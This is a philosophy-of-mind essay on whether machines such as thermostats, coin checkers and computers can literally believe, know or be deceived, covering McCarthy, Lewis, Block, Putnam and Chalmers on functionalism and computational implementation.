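# Mechanistic definitions of knowing, believing and being deceived

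## What a mechanistic definition would have to do

People often say that a laptop knows the password, that a server believes its disk is full, or that a forged message fooled the mail filter. Philosophers of mind and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether such statements are literally true and, if some are, what makes them true. One approach is to look for a mechanistic definition, which is a rule that takes a physical or computational description of a system, sometimes with its surroundings and history, and returns the system's mental states. The description can mention voltages, memory contents, causes and past events, but it can't use words like "believes" or "wants", because those are the words the definition is meant to explain.

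Engineers find it useful to talk loosely about what a machine believes. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) described a time-sharing system (a program that divides one computer among many users) that won't run someone's job. An engineer might guess that the system believes the user has just had his turn, or that his quota has run out. Engineers can often test such guesses while knowing fairly little about how the program works inside. But if a guess is right, something in the machine makes it right, and a mechanistic definition would identify what that is.

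### The coin checker

A much simpler machine is easier to argue about. One example, adapted from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is the coin checker in an American vending machine. It measures only the weight and diameter of whatever a customer inserts. If both fall within the range for a US quarter, the checker enters a physical state, Q, and the machine accepts the object. Otherwise the object drops into the return tray.

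Suppose customers insert 1,000 objects, of which 900 are quarters and 100 are slugs, worthless metal discs. The figures are invented:

| | Checker enters Q | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters | 890 | 10 | 900 |
| Slugs | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Q occurs 900 times, and in 890 of those cases (98.9 per cent) there is a quarter in the slot. The checker misclassifies twenty objects in total. A machine that accepted everything would misclassify a hundred, so measuring the objects reduces the number of errors by eighty.

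When the checker is in state Q, does it believe that there is a quarter in the slot? Does it know this on the 890 occasions when there is one? When a customer inserts a slug and the checker enters Q, has the customer deceived it? The answers can differ because "believe", "know" and "deceive" have different requirements.

### Believing, knowing and being deceived

A belief can be false, as when a person believes that eighty-four is a prime number. What a belief represents about the world is its content. If Q is a belief with the content that there is a quarter in the slot, then it is the same belief all 900 times, true in 890 cases and false in ten. The ten rejected quarters involve false beliefs only if the checker's resting state has its own content, such as "no quarter here". Otherwise, the checker has failed to form a belief.

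Most philosophers who study knowledge hold that nobody can know what is false, according to *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the online Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Allan Hazlett is one of those who disagree, and he points to sports fans who say they "knew" the home team would lose, even though it won. Most other philosophers in the field treat that as exaggeration.

Because knowledge requires truth, a definition of knowledge needs the machine's surroundings as an input. Suppose a coin checker accepts a quarter, and later a slug of exactly the same weight and diameter. Everything inside the checker could be the same both times, but the second time it can't know that there is a quarter in the slot, because there isn't one. A definition that took only the machine's interior as input would have to give the same result both times, so it could avoid mistakes only by denying the checker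 this kind of knowledge altogether.

On the usual view, believing something true isn't enough to know it. Someone who confidently bets on tails for no reason and wins didn't know the coin would land tails. The traditional analysis therefore requires that the claim is true, that the person believes it, and that the person has justification for believing it. Philosophers have contested even the belief condition. Colin Radford imagined a quiz contestant, Albert, who thinks he is guessing when he says that Elizabeth I died in 1603, but who gets so many answers right that he must once have learned them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some philosophers also recognise a weaker sense of "know" that requires only true belief, as when a teacher counts how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. People who say that a laptop knows the password probably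 mean something similar.

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from the dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false". Many philosophers find this too broad, since a white object under red light would count as a deceiver, and they add that the deceiver must act intentionally. Some also require that the false belief come through evidence, so a surgeon who plants a false belief by operating on somebody's brain hasn't deceived him. A slug at least presents the checker with a weight and a diameter, while a kick that jolted the checker into Q would be more like the surgery. All these definitions require the victim to end up with a false belief, so the slug or its user deceives the checker only if the checker has beliefs.

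Lawmakers have also had to decide whether a machine can be deceived. In a statement on the UK government's plans for fraud law, Baroness Scotland (2004) told the House of Lords that the existing offence of obtaining services by deception didn't cover giving false details to a machine, because a machine has no mind and so can't be deceived. The government proposed a new offence to cover such cases. In Australia, the NSW Parliament (2009) instead defined deception to include conduct that makes a computer or other machine respond in a way the person has no authority to bring about. We can apply that definition without asking what the checker believes, and under it the customer with the slug may well be practising deception.

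### Four ambitions

People who propose to treat belief mechanistically have different aims. The most ambitious is a full definition, which would give conditions that any system meets if and only if it has a given belief. In McCarthy's notation, this would be a formula B(W, M, s, p) that is true exactly when machine M, in world W and in state s, believes the sentence p. McCarthy didn't see how to give such a formula and thought it impossible.

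An analysis of knowledge has to fit every possible case, so a single imagined counterexample can refute it. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described thirsty travellers who see what they take to be water. It is a mirage, but when they reach the spot there happens to be water under a rock. They seem to have had a justified true belief, but they were just lucky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, and those analyses could use the word "believes", which a mechanistic definition can't take for granted. This is discouraging but not decisive, because a scientific definition can make a word more precise without matching every use of it.

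A sufficient condition for one kind of machine is far easier to find. McCarthy's formula then shrinks to B(s, p), because the machine and its world are fixed. He allowed a simple thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and matched each to a state of the device. His rule for the coin checker is that if it is in state Q, it believes that there is a quarter in the slot. But this works by stipulation. Someone else could write the same rule with "slug" in place of "quarter", and nothing in the wiring would show that they were wrong. The rule also doesn't apply to other kinds of machine.

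Another option is to claim that the mental depends on the physical without defining the mental in physical terms. This dependence is called supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first can't differ unless the second does too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* quotes David Lewis's phrase for this, "no difference of one sort without differences of another sort". If belief supervenes on the physical, then two coin checkers with the same physical make-up, surroundings and history can't differ in what they believe.

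The definition has to include surroundings and history because they can affect whether a claim is true. The philosopher Karen Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, illustrates this with a banknote. The shapes on a dollar bill depend only on the ink on the paper, but whether the bill is a dollar also depends on who printed it and where, so even a perfect copy is counterfeit. She calls the first kind of dependence local and the second global. Similarly, a counterfeit quarter could match a real one atom for atom, so whether "there is a quarter in the slot" is true depends on events at the mint as well as the physics of the checker and the disc.

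Supervenience explains very little by itself. As Bennett points out, to claim supervenience is to claim that one set of facts constrains another, without explaining why. Supervenience can also hold between unrelated facts. The fact that two plus two is four supervenes on the colour of somebody's T-shirt, because the arithmetic can't vary. Loewer (1998), in *Supervenience of the mental*, says the idea appeals because it seems to let a property depend on others without being explicable in terms of them. That suits a philosopher who accepts the dependence and has given up on finding a definition, but an engineer can't use it to work out what a particular machine believes.

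Donald Davidson argued that even someone who knew exactly how an artificial man was built could not define its mental qualities in physical terms. McCarthy took this to rule out only direct definitions, which pick out beliefs one at a time. He proposed a "second-order definition", a set of criteria for judging a whole assignment of beliefs to a machine. In a good assignment, the beliefs include obvious consequences of one another, change sensibly as information comes in, and are as consistent as possible. The machine's behaviour is also somewhat rational given those beliefs and its goals. The machine believes p if every reasonably good assignment includes p.

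The least demanding project is to attribute beliefs wherever doing so is useful, without requiring any further fact to make the attribution true. Many of McCarthy's reasons for attributing beliefs to machines are practical. Even with a complete program listing, an engineer usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and a simulation of the program and its environment might be a billion times too slow. But McCarthy wanted a bit more than convenience, and wrote that an attribution is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as about a person. He also granted that nobody needs to attribute beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and the same is surely true of the coin checker. Attributing beliefs helps modestly when describing thermostats in general, because they measure temperature by different mechanisms and what they have in common is easier to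 state as beliefs about the room.

If attributing beliefs were justified only by its usefulness, the beliefs people have would depend on who was asking. A physicist with unlimited computing power might have no use for attributing beliefs to anyone, but it would be very odd if people therefore stopped having them.

### Four tests

Whatever its ambition, a proposed definition has to face some fairly blunt questions:

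1. Does it exclude rocks?
2. Does it allow error?
3. Does it select one content rather than several?
4. Does it avoid relying on a human interpreter?

Many physical states regularly accompany something in the world. A rock, for example, warms up when the sun shines on it. If any state that regularly accompanies p were a belief that p, the rock would have beliefs about the weather. When two assignments of beliefs explain a system's behaviour equally well, McCarthy's criteria prefer the one with fewer beliefs, so a rock that doesn't change or do anything gets none. That leaves a borderline somewhere between rocks and thermostats, and it isn't obvious that a good definition must make it sharp.

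A mechanistic definition has to allow for error. McCarthy gives an example from his own house, where it was too hot upstairs. The question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. In fact a valve had stuck and neither thermostat was mistaken, but the diagnosis only makes sense if a thermostat could have been wrong. A definition on which a state's content is whatever causes that state would rule out such mistakes. Both quarters and some slugs cause Q, so Q would mean "quarter or slug of the right size", and accepting the ten slugs would no longer be an error.

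That example also shows why a definition has to choose among contents. If Q means that there is a US quarter in the slot, it is false ten times in 900. If Q means that there is a disc of a certain weight and diameter, it is never false as long as the sensors are working. The machine and its record are the same in both cases. Moving the machine to Panama, where a local coin passes the same test, would add another candidate. McCarthy also worried about rival assignments. He compared his method to solving a cryptogram, where nobody proves that the solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up except in very short messages. The comparison is reassuring for a complicated program but less so for a coin checker, which is simple enough to resemble a very short message. Perhaps a machine this simple has no single content. A definition that implies this should explain what a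 richer system has that the checker lacks.

If we choose "quarter" because the owner installed the checker to collect quarters and would be annoyed to find slugs, we explain the machine's content by what a person wants, and "wants" is a mental term. The New South Wales rule also depends on people. It doesn't mention the machine's beliefs, but whether a customer has authority to trigger a response depends on what people have permitted. McCarthy's criteria depend on people too, since a "good" assignment is one that agrees with human ideas about what the machine would believe. A defender could reply that the owner's wants will also get a mechanistic definition. That may be so, but the definition that covers the owner can't rely on the wants of a further owner.

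A definition that passed all four tests would still face one objection, the explanatory gap. This is the claim that someone could know every physical and causal fact about a system and still have no explanation of why a mental state is present.

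## Belief defined by its causes and effects

An object of the right weight and diameter puts the coin checker into state Q, and Q makes the machine accept the object. Beliefs also have causes and effects, though far more of them. According to functionalism, a state is a belief, or any other kind of mental state, because of its pattern of causes and effects within a system (its functional role), whether the system consists of neurons, silicon or anything else.

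Behaviourists had used a simpler definition, identifying each mental state with a tendency to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. But people act on beliefs and desires together. Someone who wants milk won't go to the fridge if he believes it is empty, so no single pattern of behaviour goes with wanting milk. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes how functionalists fixed this by counting other mental states among a state's causes and effects. The fix looks circular, because wanting and believing are now each defined partly in terms of the other. Hilary Putnam and David Lewis found different ways to avoid this circularity.

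### Machine tables

Putnam borrowed the idea of a machine table from computer science. For each state a machine can be in and each input it can receive, the table gives the machine's output and its next state. Block's example is a machine that sells Coke for a dime:

| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime | Coke; stay in S1 | Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

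This table shows only how S1 and S2 connect with each other and with the coins and Cokes. S2 could be a raised lever or a charged capacitor, provided that a nickel inserted in S1 leads to S2 and a second nickel then produces a Coke. The table defines both states at once, so the definitions aren't circular.

On the simplest version of machine functionalism, a person also has a table like this, but a much larger one, and each kind of mental state is one of the states in it. As a crude picture, Block treats S1 as a desire for a dime and S2 as a desire for a nickel, though he adds that no functionalist would claim a Coke machine desires anything.

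This version is awkward because a machine is in only one state of its table at a time, whereas people believe many things at once. A machine that could have or lack each of thirty independent beliefs would need 2³⁰ states, just over a billion, and in half of them it would believe that it was raining. The belief about rain is therefore something that about half a billion states have in common, rather than any single state, and the table doesn't show what those states share.

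### Lewis's method

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, gave each mental state its own role. He introduced the method with a detective who explains a murder in a country house. The detective says that X, Y and Z plotted to kill Mr Body, that X had once been Body's business partner, that Y put a bomb in the attic, and so on. Nobody in the room has heard the names X, Y and Z before, but everyone understands them by the end, because X is whoever fits X's part of the story. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the whole story, and no other trio does, then X is Plum. This follows from the story and the facts, so the detective doesn't need to guess it separately.

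Lewis treated common-sense psychology as a story of this kind. To define belief, we collect the platitudes about the mind that everybody knows, such as how people in certain states of mind tend to respond to certain stimuli, and join them into one long sentence. We then replace every mental term with a variable and claim that some set of states fits the resulting pattern. This claim is the theory's Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Belief is whatever occupies belief's place in the pattern. Since some platitudes may be false, Lewis required only that most of them hold, and he let a near fit count, as it would if the detective had got one time wrong by twenty minutes.

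Neuroscientists could then discover what a mental state is by finding out what fills its role:

- Mental state M is the state that fills role R (from the meaning of the word).
- Brain state N is the state that fills role R (from physiology).
- So M is N.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* notes that Lewis called this an identity theory. On this theory, the mental state is the brain state, just as X is Plum, though Lewis allowed that different states might fill the role in different species.

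He didn't think anybody had really invented the words "belief" and "pain" to explain behaviour. He called that story a myth, but he hypothesised that the words mean what they would have meant if it were true. He said he hadn't tested the hypothesis, but he offered one piece of evidence for it: the platitudes sound rather as if they were true by definition.

### One belief and one goal

We can try the method on a thermostat with a single belief and a single goal. The theory has three parts:

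- Cold air around the thermostat causes it to believe that the room is cold.
- Moving its switch to "heat" causes it to want the room warm.
- When it has both the belief and the goal, they cause it to send a current to the furnace. Neither does so alone.

Replace the belief with F and the goal with G, and call the whole pattern T(F, G):

T(F, G) = (cold air causes F) ∧ (switch at "heat" causes G) ∧ (F and G jointly, but not singly, cause the current)

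The Ramsey sentence is ∃F ∃G T(F, G), which means that there are two states related in this way. The definition of the belief is then:

x believes that the room is cold ⇔ ∃F ∃G [T(F, G) ∧ x is in F]

The definition of the goal is the same, except that G replaces the last F. The right-hand side contains no mental words. In an old thermostat, F might be the bending of a metal strip and G the position of a switch, while in a digital one both might be stored numbers.

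Lewis also required that only one set of states fit the pattern, and real thermostats easily fail this requirement. Suppose cold air bends the strip and the bent strip closes an electrical contact. The bend and the closed contact are both effects of cold air, and each helps the switch bring on the current, so both fit F. For Lewis, a name for whatever occupies a role names nothing if two things occupy it, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. The three platitudes aren't enough to rule out one of the two states, though a theory with more platitudes might be.

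A bigger problem is that the definition has lost the words "the room is cold" as well as the word "believes". We would have reached the same formula if we had started with "believes that the air near the strip is cold", or even "believes that the furnace ought to be on". Lewis dealt with content in a footnote, where he suggested that there is one state of belief, which relates people to propositions roughly as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. F then becomes a relation, F(x, p), and the platitudes have to cover propositions in general. For example, anyone who believes p, and believes that q is true if p is, tends to believe q.

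### McCarthy's test for a whole assignment

McCarthy's predicate B(s, p), which matches a machine's states to its beliefs, has almost the same form. When McCarthy wrote it out for his three-belief thermostat, he added only the goal that the room should be OK, so the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on and no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also doesn't need the concept of being too cold; the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is part of our language, not the thermostat's.

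McCarthy's general definition of belief is a condition β(W, M, B), which is true when B is a good account of what machine M believes in world W. The definition is second-order because it applies to the predicate B and not directly to the machine's states. McCarthy noted that Putnam had proposed a similar kind of definition for psychological properties in 1970.

To see how the seven criteria work, suppose McCarthy's time-sharing computer rejects a job from a user called Smith, and an engineer suspects the computer believes Smith's quota has run out.

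1. The beliefs should include obvious consequences of one another. If the system believes that Smith has a quota of ten hours and has used ten, it should believe that he has none left.
2. They should change in a reasonable way, through inference, incoming messages or observation, and not too quickly. The belief about Smith should change when he gets a new quota, but not when somebody else logs in.
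3. They should be as consistent as possible. McCarthy expected some machines, like some people, to have inconsistent beliefs, so it wouldn't be fatal if two parts of the system had different figures for Smith.
4. Some beliefs can express goals, in the form "It would be good if ...", and the machine should do what it believes will achieve them. If enforcing quotas is a goal, then refusing the job makes sense.
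5. If the machine makes assertions, it should believe them, unless it has a goal that involves lying. A message that Smith's quota is exhausted would support the engineer's guess.
6. Some machines should have introspective beliefs. A system that lacks Smith's figures and requests them from another computer might believe that it doesn't know them.
7. The assignment should be economical, with no more beliefs than it needs to explain the machine's behaviour and changes of state. An account that covers a family of machines is also better than one that covers a single machine.

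The thermostat does fairly well by these standards. Its beliefs are consistent, come from observation and lead to action that suits its goal, although it does no reasoning.

McCarthy also asked whether a thermostat still knows that the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He wanted to say that it does, because that description would help someone repair it. The three-part theory implies that it doesn't, because the belief and the goal no longer cause a current. A functionalist could agree with McCarthy by defining the belief by its usual role in thermostats of that type, most of which have intact wires.

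Several words in the criteria, such as "obvious", "reasonable" and "rational", are close to the mental words that a mechanistic definition has to avoid. A programmer could replace them, for example by defining "obvious" as derivable in three steps from a fixed list of rules. But McCarthy thought the criteria should stay rather vague, because he wanted them to cover a family of notions of belief. As he left it, β is more like a plan for many mechanistic definitions than a mechanistic definition itself.

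McCarthy and Lewis also treat ties differently. Lewis holds that the mental terms name nothing if two sets of states fit his pattern equally well, whereas McCarthy holds that if several assignments pass his test, the machine still has whatever beliefs they share.

### Whether rival assignments are common

It therefore matters how often rival interpretations occur. McCarthy had compared his method to solving a cryptogram, and he extended the comparison in a letter to Dennett (McCarthy, 1986). Claude Shannon had discussed how improbable a second solution is when the key is much shorter than the message. Philosophers like to imagine a chemistry textbook that is also a novel in another language, which McCarthy thought about as likely as a philosopher dying because all the air molecules had rushed away from his nose. He expected rival interpretations only where a problem has some symmetry, and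 thought that any reasonably elaborate robot would have just one interpretation.

He did know of two cryptograms that each had two sensible solutions, and left Dennett to find the second ones. One reads "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" (the prisoner is dead, he said nothing). In a simple substitution cipher, where each letter always stands for the same other letter, "mort" could also be "fort" (strong). The letter m occurs only once in the sentence and f doesn't occur at all, so the other words don't help a solver tell which is right.

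State Q is in much the same position as that m. It has one kind of cause and one effect, so few other facts about the checker could show that we had its content wrong. A belief about Smith's quota, by contrast, could affect scheduling, accounting and messages to users, so a wrong guess about its content would probably conflict with at least one of these effects. This supports McCarthy's claim that complicated systems rarely have wildly different interpretations. But the argument does much less to rule out close rivals, such as the two readings of the French sentence, which differ by one letter, or "there is a quarter in the slot" and "there is a disc of a certain size in the slot".

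Cryptograms also differ from machines in that somebody wrote the original message, so one solution is correct even when the text doesn't determine which. A machine's designer may have intended it to have certain beliefs, but β doesn't refer to the designer. McCarthy offered no proof that his criteria rule out an entirely different set of beliefs for a program that reasons with explicitly stored sentences, though he admitted that he would be somewhat embarrassed if they allowed one.

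### Arguments against reduction

Many philosophers have argued that mental concepts can't be reduced to physics. McCarthy conjectured that many of these arguments amount to rough arguments for second-order or higher-order definitions. He also hoped for a theorem showing that some second-order definitions have no first-order equivalent.

Arithmetic is an example of what he had in mind. Only one way of sorting the sentences of arithmetic into true and false obeys a few simple rules. For example, "p and q" is true exactly when both parts are, and "every number is even" is true exactly when the corresponding sentence about each number is. Yet Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out the true sentences. So a condition on a whole assignment of truth values can define something that has no direct definition in the same language. This doesn't show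 that belief is like this, but it shows that such cases exist.

A standard argument against identifying pain with a particular brain state is that creatures without brains could then never be in pain, even though such a creature could have the same machine table as a person. Block adds that it is hard to think of any physical property that all possible devices with a given table would share in a given state. This objection applies to defining pain by one physical property, but it does not apply to a definition that begins "there are states F and G such that ...".

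McCarthy took Davidson's argument to rule out only first-order definitions, but it may also apply to second-order ones. Akman (2003), in *Reading McDermott*, reports that Davidson regarded a principle of rationality as crucial to belief and thought that nothing in physical theory corresponds to it. McCarthy's fourth criterion requires behaviour that is somewhat rational, so his second-order definition faces the same difficulty unless someone can spell out rationality in computational terms.

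Other arguments apply whether the definition is first-order or second-order. Block imagines a newly created cell-for-cell duplicate of a man who remembers his bar mitzvah. The duplicate has the same functional organisation, but it can't remember a bar mitzvah it never had, and it may not know other things that the man knows. Block therefore limits functionalism to "narrow" mental states, which depend only on what is inside the person. Knowledge also depends on surroundings and history, which second-order conditions wouldn't supply either. McCarthy's conjecture is at best true of some of the arguments, which may be what he meant by "many".

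### Too many systems or too few

Functionalists also have to choose the theory that supplies the roles. Lewis chose common sense. Others, including Putnam and Jerry Fodor, wanted a scientific psychology, and Block calls their view Psychofunctionalism. He argues that with either choice, the definition will attribute mental states to systems that lack them, which he calls liberalism, or deny them to systems that have them, which he calls chauvinism.

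A small theory easily leads to liberalism. Suppose skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. An engineer could build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recording of "ouch" and two internal states that fit this pattern, and hardly anyone would think it was in pain. Adding more platitudes to the theory would exclude that machine, but Block thinks more detail won't solve the problem.

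Block's best-known example uses the population of China, which he puts at a billion. Each citizen gets a two-way radio and one line of a person's machine table. When satellites display the state on that line and the matching input signal arrives, the citizen sends the output the line specifies and changes the display to the next state. Together the citizens control an artificial body for an hour. An hour is long enough because having a machine table depends on what the system would do with other inputs as well as on what it does. If machine functionalism is true, the nation and the body together have the mental states of the person whose table they follow. Block doubts that this system has any mental states, especially feelings such as pain.

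Some functionalists reply that the nation would be far too slow to have a mind. Block answers that we might meet intelligent creatures whose conversations we could follow only through time-lapse films, and their slowness wouldn't show that they had no minds. Another reply is Putnam's stipulation, meant to exclude swarms of bees, that no organism that feels pain can be divided into parts that each have the organisation needed for pain. Against this, Block imagines tiny people in spaceships who imitate our elementary particles so well that a settler in their part of the universe gradually comes to consist of them. The settler's brain would work as before, and Block thinks he would still feel pain, so a general ban on parts with minds excludes too much.

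Block concedes that brains don't seem likely to have feelings either. He replies that we know brains can have them, because we have both brains and feelings. We have no such evidence about the nation, and we can already explain its winces another way, since people organised it to imitate ours.

This is a fairly good reason to doubt a functional definition of pain, but a weaker reason to doubt one of belief. If the artificial body told you where it had left its keys, went to get them, and looked elsewhere when they weren't there, it would be natural to say that it had had a false belief about the keys, whether or not it felt anything. A functionalist about belief can accept that the nation has beliefs without deciding whether it has feelings. The example also assumes that the nation follows the person's table, and whether the physics of a device determines which table it follows is a separate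 question.

Using scientific psychology makes the definition stricter, since a billion people with radios probably don't process information the way a brain does. But a definition based on human psychology would also deny beliefs to Martians who talked, traded and planned much as we do but had a very different psychology, and that seems plainly wrong. A broader theory could cover both species, but it would have to leave out the details in which they differ, and those may be the details that excluded the nation. Block concludes that no version of functionalism avoids both faults. For belief, at least, that seems too strong, because a theory somewhere between common sense and detailed human psychology might draw the line acceptably. Functionalists would still have to produce that theory, and Lewis gave only the general form of his platitudes and a few examples.

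### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 Block imagined a machine that converses by retrieving stored answers. Its programmers have listed every sensible typed conversation that would fit into an hour. Whenever the person types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It could discuss the weather or apologise for a misunderstanding as well as a person could. Block thought that it had no intelligence of its own, because it only searches a list.

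Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list of conversations would be too long. If there were twenty sensible lines at each of a hundred turns, the list would contain 20¹⁰⁰ conversations, or about 10¹³⁰, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. But to show that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle.

Functionalists can say that this is a problem for behaviourists but not for them, because they define belief partly by what happens inside. When a person believes that it is raining, the same state helps to explain why he recommends an umbrella and why he cancels a picnic. In the lookup machine, the remarks about the umbrella and the picnic come from separate entries, and no single state causes both. Lewis's definition can therefore exclude the machine if the platitudes require one belief to have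 many effects.

McCarthy's criteria have more trouble excluding Block's machine. The machine's state is its place in the list, and an interpreter could assign to each place the beliefs that a sensible speaker would have at that point in the conversation. These beliefs would be consistent, include their own obvious consequences, change in response to messages and match the machine's assertions. The economy criterion wouldn't exclude the machine either, because it counts beliefs, not stored entries. McCarthy could accept that the machine has beliefs. To agree with Block, he would have to add a requirement that one part of a machine's state should account for many of its actions.

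### What the coin checker believes

Under Lewis's common-sense theory, the coin checker has no beliefs. Q doesn't lead to other beliefs, and it doesn't produce different actions when combined with different desires. It always makes the machine accept the object, so we could just as well call it a decision to accept. If Q isn't a belief, a customer who inserts a slug hasn't given the checker a false belief.

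McCarthy's criteria are more permissive. Suppose we assign to Q the belief that there is a quarter in the slot, and give the checker the goal of accepting quarters. A second person assigns "there is a slug of the right size" and the goal of accepting slugs, and a third assigns "there is a disc of the right weight and diameter" and the goal of accepting such discs. All three assignments make the checker's behaviour rational. Quarters and slugs of the right size are both discs of that size, so the first two assignments should also include the third belief as an obvious consequence. It is the only belief about the object that all three share, and the economy criterion favours assigning it alone, because it explains the same behaviour with less.

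So the checker believes only that there is a disc of a certain weight and diameter in the slot, and the ten slugs haven't fooled it. One could argue that Q means "quarter" because β also takes the world W as an input, and most discs of that size in the checker's world are quarters. But none of the seven criteria specifies how to weigh such facts. McCarthy could still appeal to our ideas of what the machine would believe, but those probably come from knowing why the owner bought it.

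## Whether the physics of a device settles which program it runs

Functional definitions of belief assume that there is a fact about which states a device has and how they lead to one another. If believing that it is raining means being in a certain state of a certain program, a device has that belief only if it is running that program. Engineers rarely worry about which program a device is running, because somebody installed the program and can say what it was. But a mechanistic definition has to start from the device's physics, and several philosophers have argued that the physics fits far too many programs to settle which one is running. They include Hilary Putnam, who had originally proposed defining mental states by machine tables.

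### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them, like Block's Coke machine. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes and criticises Putnam's argument at length in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

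*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (Bishop, 2020) uses a three-state automaton with a brake that holds it in its current state. With the brake off, the automaton goes from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. A rock also changes state over time. According to Putnam, it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings constantly affect it. Between 12:00 and 12:07, let s1 be the range of states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the range in the second minute, and so on. These ranges don't overlap, since no state recurs.

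| Minute beginning | Rock's physical state | Automaton's state |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | C |
| 12:03 | s4 | A |
| 12:04 | s5 | B |
| 12:05 | s6 | C |
| 12:06 | s7 | A |

We can define a as being in s1, s4 or s7, b as being in s2 or s5, and c as being in s3 or s6. Throughout the seven minutes, b follows a, c follows b and a follows c, so the rock seems to have run the automaton. We could have filled the right-hand column with any other sequence, including seven steps of whatever program someone's brain runs when he believes it is raining. If running that program is enough to believe it is raining, the rock believes it too.

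Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s1, s4 or s7" is a list and not a genuine physical state, because he can't find an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it. Ordinary states, such as an engine being hot, also cover many different microscopic arrangements.

The philosopher John Searle made a similar claim in his lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

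Searle thought a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result, but he also objected that computation always depends on an observer. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which limits what it can be made from, whereas a computer needs only states that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock matches only a single run of the automaton. An object implements the automaton only if it would go from state a into state b however it had got into a. The rock doesn't meet this condition, because if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, it might have gone into a state that isn't in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms up degree by degree in the morning sun. If we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1,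 it seems to be a circuit that flips back and forth. But if the rock were at the same starting temperature in the evening, it may well cool down instead.

The rock also has nothing that corresponds to the parts of the program this run didn't use. Suppose the automaton has two more states, D and E, which lead to each other. A run that starts at A never reaches them, but an object that implements the whole automaton must have a state from which it would behave as D requires. Putnam's mapping doesn't supply one. Chalmers says that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he did without being a cognitive system.

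Having made these objections, Chalmers shows that Putnam could meet both of them fairly cheaply. Suppose the object contains a clock, meaning a part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever the surroundings do. Suppose it also contains a dial, meaning a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. We can then match its states to the five-state automaton like this, continuing each row for as long as the clock runs:

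| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | C | A |
| Dial at 2 | D | E | D | E |

The dial may stay at 1 for the object's whole existence, but if it had been at 2, the object would have gone from D to E and back, as the automaton requires. So even on the stricter definition, an object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers thinks most objects contain a dial, since marks on a rock would do, and probably a clock too. He concludes that automata of this kind are too simple to describe minds. They can only follow a fixed path until they repeat, whereas what a person does next depends on what happens to him.

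Requiring the right inputs and outputs doesn't solve the whole problem. Putnam accepted that a rock can't implement an automaton if it lacks the right inputs and outputs. But he argued that any object with the right behaviour implements every automaton that would behave that way, whatever happens inside it. Functionalism would then be no better than behaviourism. Chalmers answers that an object with only a clock and a dial goes through the same states whatever its inputs are, so it can't branch as the automaton does. However, the problem returns if the object also records all its inputs, because each history of inputs then leaves it in a different state, which we can match to the state the automaton would have reached.

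This definition has strange consequences. If a machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives is given a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the same automaton as a machine that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. Similarly, any two people who behaved alike would have the same mental states if each carried a video camera and a dial. Functionalists had hoped to exclude Block's lookup machine because of what happens inside it, but it may well run the same automaton as a person, because its place in the list records the whole conversation so far.

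### States with separate parts

Chalmers's solution was to use combinatorial-state automata, in which each state is a list of values, like the contents of several memory cells. The rules specify how each value depends on the earlier values and the input. To implement such an automaton, an object needs a separate physical region for each value, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require for every combination of values. These automata also suit belief better than Putnam's tables did, since people believe many things at once.

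Suppose an automaton has three cells, and the first cell becomes 1 whenever the other two differ. An engineer could test whether a device implements this rule by changing the second cell, leaving the third alone and watching the first. Putnam's rock has no separate cells to change. A single record of past inputs can't replace the separate cells either, because each cell has to respond correctly to the others, even in combinations that no history of inputs would have produced.

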